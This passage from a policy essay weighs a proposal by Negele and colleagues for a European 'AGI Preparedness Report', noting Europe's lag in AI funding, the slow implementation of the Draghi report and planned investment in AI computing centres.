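- European models are 6 to 12 months behind the best, and European start-ups receive about 6% of the world's venture funding for AI.
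- A €200 billion investment plan included only about €7 billion of new public money.
- Budget and tax measures need unanimous approval. Hungary once used its veto to delay €18 billion in aid for Ukraine.

Europe does have some leverage through ASML's lithography machines and the size of its market, but using either could provoke retaliation.

The main recommendation is that the Commission president appoint a politically powerful and technically credible author to produce an "AGI Preparedness Report" in about six months. The report would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI without becoming dependent on others, how its institutions can prepare for rapid change, and how it can contribute to international stability. For example, the author would decide which uses of AI need full European control, as military uses probably do, and where Europe can accept foreign systems.

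Negele and colleagues defend commissioning a report about an urgent problem, even though it may look like a way to avoid acting. They argue that Europe may get only a few attempts, and that spending hundreds of billions on data centres could be wasteful if AI methods change. They have a good case under the threshold rule, because six months of expert work costs little compared with one large mistake and is useful on almost any timeline.

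The greater risk is that nobody follows the advice. The proposal is modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A year after that report appeared, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations, a rate at which the full list would take almost nine years. If Europe had received an AGI plan in mid-2026 and followed it at the same pace, it would have finished in 2035, halfway through the period in which Negele and colleagues think AGI could arrive. In September 2026 the European Parliament's research service wrote that the weaknesses Draghi identified remained largely unresolved (EPRS, 2026).

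The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the views of over 100 experts, who said the next one to two years could be decisive for Europe. They called computing infrastructure and the energy to run it the most urgent priorities for that period. In November, von der Leyen said Europe planned seven large AI computing centres for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026).

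Negele and colleagues warn that investments like these could go to waste. Europe could limit this risk by making data centres faster to build without paying for all of them. The Centre for Future Generations proposes special zones where companies can get permits for data centres quickly. Europe could then expand sooner if transformative AI comes early, and private investors would bear more of the loss if it comes late.
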